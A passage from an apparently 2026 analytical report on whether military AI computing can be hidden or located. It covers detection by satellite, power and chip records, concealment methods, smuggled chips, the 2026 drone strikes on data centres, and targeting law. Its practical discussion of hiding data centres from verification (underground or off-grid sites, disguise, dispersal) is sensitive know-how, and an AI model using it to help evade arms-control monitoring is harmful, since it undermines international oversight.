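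SatVu's example infrared image of a data centre shows a bitcoin mine in Texas. The image clearly shows which parts of the mine's electrical yard are under load, but an AI data centre's yard could look much the same. Analysts would need other evidence to learn what the machines are working on, because heat and power show only how hard they are working.

The open databases have the same problem. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic rent computing from Oracle, Amazon and others, and Epoch AI says the arrangement for a particular site is often secret. Even at Omaha, where Google owns the chips, Epoch AI lists Google DeepMind as the user but marks this "speculative". *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (2026) describes a program trained to pick out AI data centres from features such as power capacity and cooling. The researchers treated a site with no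 public evidence of AI as unknown rather than as an ordinary data centre, because so few owners disclose what they run.

Some uses of a data centre may be recognisable from its electricity consumption. During training, thousands of chips calculate together and then pause to exchange results, so their power draw rises and falls in a regular rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) models this as a drop of about 30% roughly once a second, and tests whether a detector can pick it out of a whole site's consumption. The test uses mostly synthetic data, so the detector's false-alarm rate would hold at a real site only if the site's other loads behaved as the paper assumes. The detector also needs a meter on the site's supply that takes readings many times a second, which an outsider is unlikely to have. Even a perfect detector would show only that someone was training a model,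 not whether the model was for military or civilian use.

The Pentagon has not named the buildings behind its classified networks, so a rival could know the address, power and owner of every large American data centre and still not know which of them, if any, was sorting military drone footage on a given day. This ignorance protects a particular job better than it protects a building, because an attacker who believes the work is in one of three known sites can strike all three, though this would mean hitting two commercial data centres that may have nothing to do with the war.

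### How much of the world's AI computing open researchers have found

When Epoch AI opened its public database in November 2025, it covered 13 American sites with about 15% of the world's AI computing capacity. By July 2026, it covered more than 60 sites, including some still under construction, and about 27% of capacity (Liang, 2026, *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*). On 3 December 2026, Epoch AI put its coverage at 46%, with a 90% interval from 30% to 79%. The interval is so wide that the increase since July may be much smaller than the estimates suggest.

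The other 54% may be uncounted rather than hidden, because Epoch AI looks for the biggest sites first and leaves out most of those that opened before 2024. It says that many data centres below 100 megawatts could together hold a significant share of the total. Most of these have probably never been concealed. The share that Epoch AI estimates it covers roughly tripled in the thirteen months to December, even as the world's stock of chips grew, and a likely reason is that the team looked at more places.

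The figure also depends on geography, because most of the sites in the database are in the United States, where permits are often online and companies like to advertise their projects. Liang counts only three in China. Cottier and Bye have since searched the main Chinese hubs and closely reviewed several of the top candidates. They found only two sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger, so the Chinese list is short partly because sites there are smaller. Researchers with other aims find other sites. Strider and SCSP's *China's AI Infrastructure Surge* (2025) maps Chinese AI data centres and the organisations behind them, and Cleanview's *Data Center Construction Just Slowed for the First Time* describes a commercial database that tracks the construction of more than a thousand American data centres of all kinds.

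The figure also doesn't measure what intelligence services see. They have their own satellites, can intercept communications and recruit people inside companies, and don't depend on news reports to learn which county a site is in. They may also have missed sites that Epoch AI has found, since they have many other things to look for. No public source gives their coverage. Still, a small institute using purchased images and public documents has found an estimated 46% of the world's AI computing, or at least 30% if the lower end of its own interval is right. A ministry planning a secret data centre has to assume that a hostile intelligence service can do at least as well, and it can't find out how much better.

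## How far concealment can go at each size

The owners of almost all the buildings in the last section had not tried to hide them. A state that wants a secret data centre can choose its site, power supply and staff with secrecy in mind. In July 2026 Koopmanschap and Barten judged how well outsiders could find AI facilities of four sizes, with and without efforts to hide them.

| Capacity (H100-equivalents) | Server power | Cooling outside | No effort to hide | Deliberate hiding |
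|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | Nothing distinctive to look for | Nothing distinctive to look for |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, like a hospital's | Hard to tell from other buildings | Harder still |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or a large chiller plant | Mostly detectable, chiefly by satellite | A hidden site is possible |
| 100,000 | 100 MW | The same, on a larger scale | Detectable | Difficult to hide, but not impossible |

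The signs fade because a smaller facility uses more ordinary equipment, so more buildings look like it. The smallest size in the table fits inside a 12-metre container. It uses a type of cooling unit found on 43% of American commercial buildings, and millions of businesses each draw about as much electricity. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. A searcher who lowers the threshold from 10 megawatts to 0.1 has at least seven times as many data centres to check, plus the supermarkets and cold stores that resemble them.

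The defence ministry in the earlier example needs ten B300 servers, or 180 H100-equivalents, to run ten copies of a large model. That is close to the smallest size, and a satellite has almost no chance of detecting it. The fleet of 10,000 servers is equivalent to 180,000 H100s, which is larger than any size in the table.

Koopmanschap and Barten admit they know little about deliberate hiding. The last column is based on reasoning about equipment, not on a test in which one team hid a data centre and another looked for it. They also say intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites than researchers using open sources can. Their analysis covers only AI accelerators, so it excludes a facility full of gaming chips.

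Searchers detect a site's power use and cooling rather than its computing, so a country with less efficient chips can hide less computing at a given power level. At the efficiency of Huawei's Horinger site, 10 megawatts of IT power runs only about 4,800 H100-equivalents.

A state can probably run far more AI agents in a building of a given size than it could two years ago. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* estimates how many requests from AI agents the world's chips could serve at once. According to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian summary of the work, this capacity rose 4.6 times between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, while peak computing rose 2.6 times. In the model behind the estimate, one Nvidia GB300 has eight times the capacity of the older H200. The gain may be smaller in practice, because the GB300 managed only about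 half the calculated throughput in a check with Kimi K3. It also uses more electricity than the H200.

### What hiding can suppress

Putting a data centre underground hides its halls and much of its equipment from satellite images. But nearly all the electricity it uses still turns into heat, so a 10-megawatt facility has to release about 10 megawatts of heat somewhere. It also needs entrances, a power supply and a place to put the excavated rock. The digging may be more visible than the finished site. Nearby vibration sensors might detect the machinery, but Koopmanschap and Barten point out that the owner could dampen the vibration.

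Tunnelling is also slow, which matters more for computing than for most military equipment. A surface data centre already takes 18 to 30 months to complete. If the tunnels add two years, the owner has to either install older chips or delay buying chips until the end of construction. Expanding an underground site also requires more digging, while a company with spare land can build another hall on the surface.

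The owner can instead disguise a data centre by leaving the building in view and lying about what it does. Calling it an aluminium smelter or a chemical plant would explain its large, constant power load and its waste heat. But a real smelter takes in alumina and sends out metal, so someone watching the trucks might notice that no metal is leaving. Putting the servers inside a working factory solves that problem, but the factory's power supply then limits how many there can be. It is easier to run secret military work in an ordinary commercial data centre, though its location is public, so this hides only what the computers are doing.

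A data centre that runs off-grid leaves no records with an electricity company. Koopmanschap and Barten consider this fairly straightforward at any size, and think that American policies encouraging data centres to supply their own power may make it look normal. The generators are harder to hide, because they give off heat and need a pipeline or regular fuel deliveries. A gas plant that turns 40% of its fuel energy into electricity burns 250 megawatts of gas to supply 100 megawatts, and gives off the other 150 as heat. The servers turn their 100 megawatts into heat too, so the site gives off 250 megawatts of heat instead of the 100 it would give off on grid power.

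A state can combine these methods. An underground site with its own generators, for example, would be missing from the grid records and hard to recognise from above, but it would need fuel, exhaust outlets and more construction workers. Building one is a modest engineering job at 1 megawatt, but at 100 megawatts it's a major project that many people have to know about.

### Spreading the work over small sites

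The 20 sites of 5,000 H100s that Scher and Thiergart imagined would each draw about 6 megawatts. Open researchers have succeeded in finding sites that draw 10 megawatts, but a satellite search might miss all 20 of these smaller ones, which would hold 100,000 H100s in total. It would still be uncertain whether the sites could train a model together.

In ordinary training, the chips exchange their adjustments to the weights after every step. For a model with a trillion weights at two bytes each, each exchange is 2 terabytes. If a step takes ten seconds, each site has to send about 1,600 gigabits a second, far more than an ordinary leased line can carry. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind published DiLoCo, a method that reduces this traffic. Each group of machines trains its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps before the groups combine their changes. In a test with eight groups,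 DiLoCo performed as well as ordinary training while communicating 500 times less. The same reduction would cut the average traffic in the trillion-weight example to 3.2 gigabits a second, but the models in the test had only a few hundred million weights.

Later projects were larger. In November 2024 the company Prime Intellect finished training INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights, on servers spread over three continents. The training run used at most 14 servers at a time, or about a hundred H100s. In 2025 the company used scattered machines to post-train a model with 32 billion weights. This work is easier to spread out because most of the machines only generate attempts at a task and need new weights from time to time. Microsoft announced in November 2025 that it had linked its large Fairwater sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta through its own dedicated fibre network so that they could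 train models together.

These examples show small models trained over slow connections, and large known sites joined by very fast ones. A secret programme would need to train a large model over connections that attract no attention, which is harder than either. In July 2026, Koopmanschap and Barten still left the pace of progress in low-bandwidth training to future research. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, a 2026 analysis, assumes that Chinese companies probably can't use the chips they rent abroad for large-scale training because of network delays. One reader commented that delay is not a serious barrier, and that rules on exporting Chinese data matter more. The reader may be right about the delay, since DiLoCo needs so little communication.

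Running finished models is much easier to spread out, because the copies don't have to communicate with one another. The ministry could divide its 10,000 servers among 100 buildings. Each building would have 1,800 H100-equivalents and draw about 1.65 megawatts of IT power, so none would stand out from above.

But each extra site gives the adversary another chance to find one. Suppose that each of 20 sites has a 5% chance of being found in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that all 20 stay secret that year is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. If one is found, the owner loses only a twentieth of the computing, but the adversary learns what the other sites look like and perhaps who supplied them.

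### Counting chips instead of buildings

A searcher who can't find a data centre can try to account for its chips. Scher and Thiergart prefer this approach because a few companies make nearly all AI chips, while a data centre can be almost anywhere. Koopmanschap and Barten add that no state can currently make leading AI chips in a secret factory, because the factory would be too large and complex to hide. A secret cluster therefore has to get its chips from known factories.

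Koopmanschap and Barten start from the 4.5 million AI chips, out of 20.2 million, that Epoch AI did not trace to a named company. (These are almost certainly H100-equivalents rather than individual chips, because Epoch AI estimates that about 20 million H100-equivalents had been sold by the end of 2025.) They think investigators could still trace many of the 4.5 million, leaving something like a million unaccounted for. They treat this as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster.

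The limit of a million H100-equivalents rules out very little. It is nearly as much as Colossus 2 has, and it would allow ten hidden clusters of the largest size in the table. The remainder also does not show that any such cluster exists, because most of the owners that Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* groups under "Other" are probably ordinary businesses that nobody has looked into.

The total is also out of date. If the world's stock has kept growing 2.6 times a year, it reached about 33 million H100-equivalents by mid-2026. With the same untraced share, the gap would have grown from 4.5 million to about 7.3 million. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* finds that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. Epoch AI reports that Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of Google's TPU chips in the third quarter of 2026. An error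 of a few percent in the world total is now enough to hide a cluster of several hundred thousand H100-equivalents.

Some chips are also between the factory and the data centre at any time. Assuming chips take three months to enter service, Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were running. The other 4 million were nearly as many as the untraced chips. A missing shipment could go unnoticed for months because it would look like a late one.

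A bigger weakness of the sum as a test for secret military computing is that it traces only owners. Five American companies held 71% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. If the US government arranged for one of them to put 50,000 accelerators in an unmarked building, the ownership records would still be correct. Chip accounting is more useful against a state that must import its chips.

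### Claims about hidden Chinese computing

China is the main case of this kind, because the United States restricts which chips it can buy. ChinaTalk's estimate is that Chinese organisations can use about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval of 1.8 to 4.8 million. It has four parts:

- about 1,026,000 that they rent in data centres abroad
- about 904,000 made by Chinese companies
- about 460,000 bought legally from foreign companies
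- about 452,000 smuggled into China

A second ChinaTalk estimate, based on how much computing China's models would need, gave nearly the same total. The agreement is encouraging, but both estimates have wide margins of error, and ChinaTalk says its number is very unlikely to be highly accurate.

The rented computing is hidden only in that outsiders don't know how much of it Chinese customers use. The buildings belong to known companies in places such as Malaysia. A military that relied on this computing in a war would also risk a foreign government cutting off access.

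A secret stockpile is more likely to come from the smuggled chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that these totaled 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Public allegations account for almost 300,000. Most of the rest comes from an assumption about how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI's central guess is that outsiders detect about a quarter of it, partly because about a quarter of tax evasion is detected. If the true detection rate were 80%, the total would be much smaller.

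Courts have not yet tested most of the allegations either. In the largest case, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers, but in the indictment they explicitly trace only $510 million worth to China. In another case, Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but when Nvidia checked Megaspeed's sites, it found equipment equivalent to about 86,000. The other 50,000 or so may be in China or elsewhere.

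The cases with a clear military connection are far smaller. C4ADS (2026), which investigates illicit networks, found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026, enough to fill seven servers with eight chips each. Most of the buyers had ties to the government and the defence industry.

There is good evidence that many chips reached China illegally, but no public proof that they are housed together in a secret data centre. The trade seems to involve many buyers. Epoch AI cites press reports of about 70 to 100 sellers and of orders for 200 or 300 chips, and one order for 2,000. If all 660,000 H100-equivalents were in one place, that site would have eight times the capacity of Horinger, and open researchers have found no site in China close to that size. ChinaTalk also doubts how well smuggled chips work in large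 clusters, because Nvidia won't service them. This evidence is consistent with a hidden military cluster of a few thousand chips, and also with there being no hidden military cluster.

### Secret programmes and the people in them

A data centre also has builders, technicians, guards and suppliers. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) treat whistleblowers, staff interviews and intelligence work as three separate layers of verification, and satellite images as a less robust supplement. They also say that the effectiveness of all three layers is unclear. Whistleblowing depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are, and interviews depend on how well those people can lie.

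The risk of exposure rises with the number of people who know about the project. Suppose each of them has a 0.1% chance of exposing it each year. The chance of exposure is then about 5% a year with 50 people and about 63% with 1,000. A few racks in a basement might need fewer than 50 people, while building a 100-megawatt site would take well over 1,000, though most of them needn't know what it is for.

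The Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb, employed more than 100,000 people at its peak, few of whom knew its purpose. The United States kept it secret from Germany and Japan until it announced the bombing of Hiroshima on 6 August 1945, but the Soviet Union had known of it for years. In April 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov wrote to Stalin that Western journals had stopped publishing articles on nuclear fission, which suggested to him that the work had become secret. Spies inside the project, including the physicists Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, later passed on details of the bomb. AI researchers suddenly leaving their jobs or ceasing to publish could be a similar clue, and Koopmanschap and Barten list monitoring researchers' employment as one way to find hidden computing.

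The Soviet Union later kept a large programme secret for longer, about 15 years, by disguising it as civilian industry. From the early 1970s it developed biological weapons through Biopreparat, which had many sites and appeared to make medicines and vaccines. Western governments had suspicions, especially after an anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk in 1979, but learned the scale of the work only after the scientist Vladimir Pasechnik defected to Britain in October 1989.

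Iran's enrichment plant at Fordow, inside a mountain near the city of Qom, stayed secret for less time. Iran told the International Atomic Energy Agency about it on 21 September 2009, apparently after learning that Western governments knew. Four days later the leaders of the United States, Britain and France announced it. American officials said they had followed the site for years, but they didn't fully explain how they had found it. The agency later obtained commercial satellite images that showed construction between 2002 and 2004 and again from 2006. Anyone could have bought such images, but they would have needed a reason to look at that mountain.

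This list is biased towards successful searches, because it can't include a programme that nobody ever found. The cases also come from nuclear and biological weapons, whose materials and equipment leave their own traces, while a small AI facility uses machines that thousands of companies own. But the owner of a leading AI cluster has to buy new equipment every few years to keep up, which Fordow's builders didn't have to do.

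### How the chances of discovery combine

Suppose, only as an example, that satellite searches, chip records and human sources each have a 30% chance of revealing a hidden site in a given year. If the three are independent, the chance that all of them fail in the first year is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%, so the chance of discovery is about 66%. Over two years, the chance that all fail drops to 0.7⁶, or about 12%, and the chance of discovery rises to about 88%.

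This favors the searcher, but the methods are not independent, because a state with a loyal workforce and a careful security service will be better at protecting all of its secrets. Suppose that half of all secret projects are careless and half are careful, and that each method has a 55% chance a year of finding a careless project and a 5% chance of finding a careful one. The average is still 30%.

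| | Found within one year | Found within two years |
|---|---|---|
| Three independent methods at 30% each | 66% | 88% |
| Careless projects (55% each) | 91% | 99% |
| Careful projects (5% each) | 14% | 26% |
| Average of careless and careful | 53% | 63% |

The second year adds much less to the chance of detection than a simple sum implies, because most projects still hidden after the first year are careful ones. The detection methods also depend on one another in practice. Satellite analysts usually need a lead from a permit, a purchase or a person, and without one they may never point the satellites at the right place. Baker and colleagues' three layers based on people may also be less separate than they look, because a programme with few staff, all of them loyal, weakens both the whistleblower scheme and the interviews, and makes it harder for spies to recruit anyone.

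The dependence can also help the searcher. With one good tip, analysts know where to look and customs investigators know which company to check, so a weak first sign can quickly lead to confirmation. The owner of a secret site has to plan for both cases without knowing which applies.

### A scenario for 2029

In Plan A, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a research group that writes detailed scenarios about AI, the United States and China agree to slow AI development and keep track of each other's chips. One branch assumes a covert project with about 500,000 H100-equivalents, against a projected world total of about 200 million at the start of 2029. Satariano, Mozur and colleagues reach about the same world total for the end of 2028 in *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence* by extending Epoch AI's growth rate.

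The covert project would have 0.25% of the world's computing. The group expects it to progress slowly, because about half of the 200 million would go to AI research and development, which is 200 times what the covert project would have. Its pace depends partly on how many research advances leak to it from the open projects. The group also thinks the other side would very likely discover a project of this size, though it is less sure of this than of the slow progress.

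By its estimate, a Chinese diversion effort that began a year before the agreement might obtain between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing (80% interval) without giving the United States clear evidence. On a total of 200 million H100-equivalents, that is 200,000 to 2.8 million. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the group expects the two governments to trace 98.5% of existing chips using inspectors and the chip makers' customer records, which rivals without an agreement would mostly lack.

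Half a million H100-equivalents would still be difficult to hide physically. On B300 servers, they would need about 460 megawatts of IT power, or 46 sites of 10 megawatts each. Newer chips would reduce the number of sites, perhaps by half by 2029.

A military might also be content with much less computing. The group's comparison is about a race to build the most advanced AI, in which having 0.25% of the world's computing is a severe handicap, but that share is a lot for running existing models. Half a million H100-equivalents would fill nearly 28,000 B300 servers, almost three times the large fleet in the ministry's example. A command staff that needs ten servers would use less than a thousandth of those 28,000.

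## What attacks on data centres have done so far

At least three armed forces attacked data centres from the air in 2026: Iran's in the Gulf, Russia's in Ukraine and Ukraine's in Russia. The buildings they are known to have hit were ordinary commercial or government sites, so the attacks are a poor test of whether concealment works. They are much better evidence of what a strike does to a data centre and of how little outsiders can learn about the strike's military effect.

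### The Amazon sites in the Gulf

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026. Before sunrise the next day, Iranian Shahed drones hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), according to *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, a commentary from the British defence institute RUSI. A third AWS site, in Bahrain, was also damaged.

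AWS first said that "objects" had caused sparks and a fire at one building, according to w.media's *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes*. On 2 March, AWS blamed drones. The strikes had damaged the buildings and cut power to equipment, and in some places water used to fight the fires caused further damage.

AWS groups its data centres into regions, each with at least three availability zones. A zone is one or more data centres with their own power, cooling and network. If one zone fails, the others are supposed to take over its work. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* reports that the UAE region lost two of its three zones on 1 March and the Bahrain region lost one. Several large UAE banks, two payments firms and the ride-hailing company Careem reported disruptions.

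AWS's estimates of the repair time kept growing. 404 Media quotes an early update in which AWS expected to restore connections in "several hours" and a later one in which it expected recovery to take "at least a day". Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) reports that by 3 March the company was warning of a "prolonged" recovery. In April the Bahrain region lost a second zone and became unavailable altogether.

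On 15 September AWS said it could not restore the Bahrain region or one of the UAE zones. The damage had exceeded what its services "are designed to withstand", according to a Reuters report in The Times of Israel, *Amazon's AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*. AWS was still working on the other two UAE zones and said its next update on Bahrain would come in early 2027.

Accounts differ on whether Iran hit the Bahrain site directly in March. Kahn (2026) writes in *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* that drones or missiles struck all three sites. AWS said that a drone strike close to the Bahrain site damaged it, while RUSI attributes the damage to debris. AWS's account is probably right, because the company had already admitted two direct hits and had little reason to deny a third. Tangermann (2026) writes in *Iran Drone Strikes on Amazon Data Centers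 Are Permanently Deleting Customer Data* that Iranian drones struck Amazon's Bahrain data centres again in April.

A near miss doesn't show what Iran was aiming at. Iran's Fars News Agency said the Bahrain site was a deliberate target, but in November the Slovenian newspaper article *Podatkovni centri so nova tarča v vojaških spopadih* (Delo) still called this unclear. The stated reason also depends on the translation. Kahn quotes Fars as saying the aim was "to identify the role of these centers" in supporting the enemy's military and intelligence work, while in The Intercept's (2026) version, taken from Iranian state television, the aim was to highlight that role. Tom's Hardware writes that Iran attacked because AWS hosts American military work there. It matters in law whether Iran attacked to find out what the sites did or because it thought it already knew.

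RUSI thinks it highly unlikely that Iran knew whether the American or Israeli military used these buildings. It suggests that Iran also wanted to scare investors away from the Gulf and disrupt daily life.

Nobody has shown that the attacks affected military AI. DefenseScoop's *Commercial data centers emerge as targets in modern warfare* reports that when asked whether the three sites held American military work, AWS referred the reporter to its public updates. Sean Gorman, an Air Force contractor, told her that AWS keeps classified and sensitive government operations in the United States, although some contractors' data might have been in the Gulf. Kahn points out that the American military runs Claude on AWS, and RUSI says it runs the Maven Smart System on AWS too. But AWS has 39 regions, and neither source says this work runs in Bahrain or the UAE.

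The sites were not secret. AWS doesn't usually say how many data centres it has, but it does publish which countries they are in. Mike Chapple, who teaches information technology at the University of Notre Dame, says in *Iran's revenge* (Chan, 2026) that such large buildings are hard to hide.

### Iran's lists of targets

On 11 March Tasnim, a semi-official Iranian news agency, listed dozens of sites in the region as "Enemy Technology Infrastructure". According to The Intercept, they included data centres owned by Microsoft and Google.

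A second list followed on 31 March, this time of companies. Iran's Revolutionary Guards named 18 as targets, according to IntelliNews' *IRGC threatens to strike US tech companies in retaliation for assassinations* (2026). Sixteen are American. Most of these are technology companies, such as Microsoft, Google, Oracle, Nvidia and Palantir, but the list also includes Boeing, Tesla and the bank JP Morgan. The other two, G42 and Spire Solutions, are based in the Gulf. Quartz gives the same 18 names, which do not include Amazon. Vogt and Kollars include Amazon's cloud business, AWS, in their Modern War Institute article, probably because they confused the two lists.

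The Guards accused technology companies of designing and tracking assassination targets, and threatened to destroy one company's facility for each further assassination from 8 pm Tehran time on 1 April. They told people living within a kilometre of the companies' sites to leave. Vogt and Kollars report that an attack damaged an Oracle data centre in Dubai about a month after the first strikes.

Iran repeated the threat in October. Its security chief said that data centres and undersea cables would be targets if the fighting resumed, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine's Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*.

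### Russian strikes on Ukrainian data centres

Russia began a campaign against Ukrainian data centres and telecommunications in September 2026. Between 23 September and early October it damaged or destroyed data centres belonging to at least eight companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's Yandex data centers housing two top supercomputers*. CNews' *Поражен крупный центр обработки данных ВСУ* (2026), a Russian report, collects the Russian defence ministry's reasons for some of the strikes:

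- De Novo, in Kyiv, processed intelligence for the armed forces.
- New-Telco was a key exchange point for the Ukrainian defence ministry's internet traffic.
- United DC provided international communications for Ukraine's intelligence services.
- Vodafone and Omega Telecom, in Kyiv, supplied the armed forces with fast internet.
- A data centre of the bank Ukrsibbank, also in Kyiv, collected, processed and stored intelligence.

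CNews gives no evidence for any of these claims. Most of them concern communications, and none mentions AI.

The latest strike was in Dnipro on the night of 2 December. CNews writes that the site processed intelligence and satellite images, but the ministry statement it quotes says only that the site supplied communications and fast internet for that processing. The processing itself may have happened elsewhere. The extent of the damage is not public.

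The best-documented case is the Russian attack on 23 September that destroyed a data centre in Kyiv owned by MiroHost, a web-hosting company. The staff were in a shelter elsewhere. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Наше цифрове життя все більше залежить від дата-центрів. Як ми їх захищаємо?* that only about one customer in 20 was affected, because MiroHost had reserved computing capacity in Poland, the Czech Republic and Slovakia. Other attacks had wider effects. One temporarily left 100,000 households without internet, according to Daily Sabah's *Drone hits data center of Russia's 'Google' in 1st for Ukraine war*.

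Most of the targets were known commercial companies. Ukraine runs Delta, the system its forces use to follow the battle, on the public cloud, according to RUSI. None of these accounts reports an interruption to Delta, but a government at war has good reason to keep one quiet, so the lack of reports is weak evidence that none occurred.

### Ukrainian strikes on Yandex and Sberbank

Ukraine responded by attacking three of the five large data centres owned by Yandex, Russia's main search engine and one of its two leading AI developers. Drones hit Sasovo on 8 October, Kaluga on 9 October and a site in the Vladimir region on 10 or 11 October. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, didn't explicitly claim the strikes, but he said Russia kept hitting Ukrainian data centres and added, "We always respond in mirror-like fashion", according to The Free Press Journal's *Russian AI Giant Yandex Hit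 By Second Drone Strike In Two Days*.

At first it wasn't clear that Yandex was the target. The Kyiv Independent's *Russia's largest Yandex data center reportedly hit in drone attack* points out that the Sasovo data centre is on the grounds of a machine-tool plant that supplies Russia's defence industry and has been under British sanctions since 2024. The two strikes that followed, and Zelensky's remark, make it unlikely that the data centre was hit by accident.

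Sasovo and Vladimir shut down completely, and Kaluga lost several modules. After the first strike, Yandex said its main consumer services were working, although users reported problems with its email and payments. The disruption became severe after the third strike. A person who knows Yandex's systems told the news site The Bell that the company can cope with losing one data centre, but that losing two causes serious problems and losing three could threaten its core services (quoted in UA.News' *Drone strikes could have disabled all three of Yandex's supercomputers*).

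The sites also housed Yandex's three supercomputers, two at Sasovo and one in the Vladimir region. Yandex built them from Nvidia A100 chips and used them to train its language model, YandexGPT. They must have stopped when the buildings shut down, but Yandex hasn't said whether they are damaged. UA.News' *Ukrainian strikes have set back the development of AI in Russia* (2026) cites the science news site T-Invariant, which claims that soot got into the servers and caused short circuits, that cleaning could take up to six months, and that replacing the chips under sanctions would take years. Nobody has confirmed these claims.

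These machines were small by current standards. Tom's Hardware lists the largest, Chervonenkis, at 21.53 petaFLOPS in 64-bit arithmetic. Nvidia rates the A100 at up to 19.5 teraFLOPS at that precision, so Chervonenkis must have at least 1,100 chips, and probably a few hundred more because real machines run below their rated speed. An A100 has about a third of the computing capacity of an H100, so Chervonenkis is equivalent to roughly 500 H100s, less than 1% of the capacity of Huawei's site at Horinger. It would draw only a megawatt or two. It would have been hard to find from above in a building of its own, but Yandex kept it in a large data centre that the company had advertised.

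Yandex made a slight attempt to conceal its data centres. The news outlet Verstka found that Yandex's own online maps blurred four of them, including Sasovo and Kaluga, according to The Insider's *Drones attack two Yandex data centers in two days*. It isn't known when the blurring began. The blurring could have achieved very little, because city documents and announcements by the grid operator described the Kaluga site.

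On 14 October drones hit a data centre at Balakovo owned by Sberbank, Russia's largest bank and the other leading AI developer. The Council on Foreign Relations describes the site as still under construction, and KSL's *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's top data center in attack on AI ambitions*, a Reuters report, says that the supercomputer planned for it is due to start in 2027. Sberbank said all its services were running normally. Commentators mentioned in KSL took this as a sign that Sberbank protects its sites better than Yandex, but losing a building that it had not yet started to use would hardly affect the bank's services. The site was not secret either, since a state news agency had reported the plans in 2024.

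Later in October, drones damaged a finance ministry data centre near Gorodets that reportedly held tax databases, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drone attacks hammer Russia's finance ministry data center*.

No public evidence shows that any of these attacks reduced the Russian armed forces' use of AI. The closest to a claimed effect on the war was Zelensky's suggestion that automated propaganda accounts on social media had become less active after the Yandex strikes. Others soon disputed this. Tom's Hardware reports that the accounts' traffic collapsed and then moved to undamaged data centres. Damage to the supercomputers could delay future models that the Russian military might want, but Russian forces could keep using existing models if they had other chips to run them.

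### Losing a service, losing data and losing chips

Reports that a strike "destroyed" a data centre can refer to three different losses, and each takes a different amount of time to repair.

| Site | Service | Data | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, UAE | Two of three zones offline on 1 March, recovery incomplete in September | Data held only in one zone lost | No public figure |
| Amazon, Bahrain | Whole region unavailable since April | Data without a copy elsewhere lost | No public figure |
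| MiroHost, Kyiv | About one customer in 20 affected | No public figure | Building destroyed |
| Yandex, three sites | Widespread outages in Russia and some abroad | No confirmed loss | Fate of the supercomputers unconfirmed |
| Sberbank, Balakovo | No reported outage | No reported loss | No confirmed loss |

A service can return within minutes if another building has a copy of the software and spare capacity to run it. MiroHost had arranged this in advance. Russian companies may now find this harder, because nearly 90% of the country's cloud capacity is in use, according to industry sources cited in TechRadar's *Ukrainian drone strikes hit Russian data centers across six regions* (2026).

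Data can survive an attack only if somebody copied it beforehand. AWS advised its Bahrain customers to move after the first strike in March, and most had done so by the time the second zone failed in April. AWS says it tried everything to recover the remaining customers' data but was "unable to restore access". Markovic (2026), in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*, and other reporters describe this as permanent loss. The weights of a military model could be lost in the same way if the owner kept every copy in one region, though that would be careless, since a copy fits on one disk.

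Destroyed chips have to be replaced. Amazon can order new ones, and says it is replacing the damaged equipment in the UAE. Yandex's A100s are from a generation Nvidia launched in 2020, but sanctions force Russian buyers to use expensive middlemen. Losing the same number of servers would therefore set a Russian owner back much further than an American one. Published models of larger attacks have to make assumptions about all three losses, and the 2026 strikes provide few numbers for the third.

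### The legal test for a target

Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, allows attacks only on military objectives. Under Article 52(2), an object such as a building has to pass both parts of a test:

- By its nature, location, purpose or use, it makes "an effective contribution to military action".
- Destroying, capturing or disabling it offers "a definite military advantage" in the circumstances at the time.

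If there is doubt about whether a building that normally serves civilians is a military objective, the attacker must presume that it is civilian. Even if the building is a military objective, the rule of proportionality in Article 51(5)(b) forbids an attack if the expected civilian deaths, injuries and damage to civilian objects would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage that the attacker anticipates. The attacker must also take feasible precautions to reduce this harm.

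Russia and Ukraine are parties to the protocol. The United States, Israel and Iran are not, but lawyers generally consider its basic rules on targets to be customary law that binds every state. The United States interprets "military action" more broadly than most governments do, to include industries that sustain an enemy's ability to fight. Under that interpretation, a data centre that keeps a war economy running could qualify as a lawful target even if it has no military customers.

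Some data centres are easy to classify as military. Microsoft, for example, reserves two of its American cloud regions for the Pentagon. Ioannis Kalpouzos, a visiting law professor at Harvard, told The Intercept that a centre used "solely or primarily" for military purposes is a lawful target.

### A building that serves soldiers and banks

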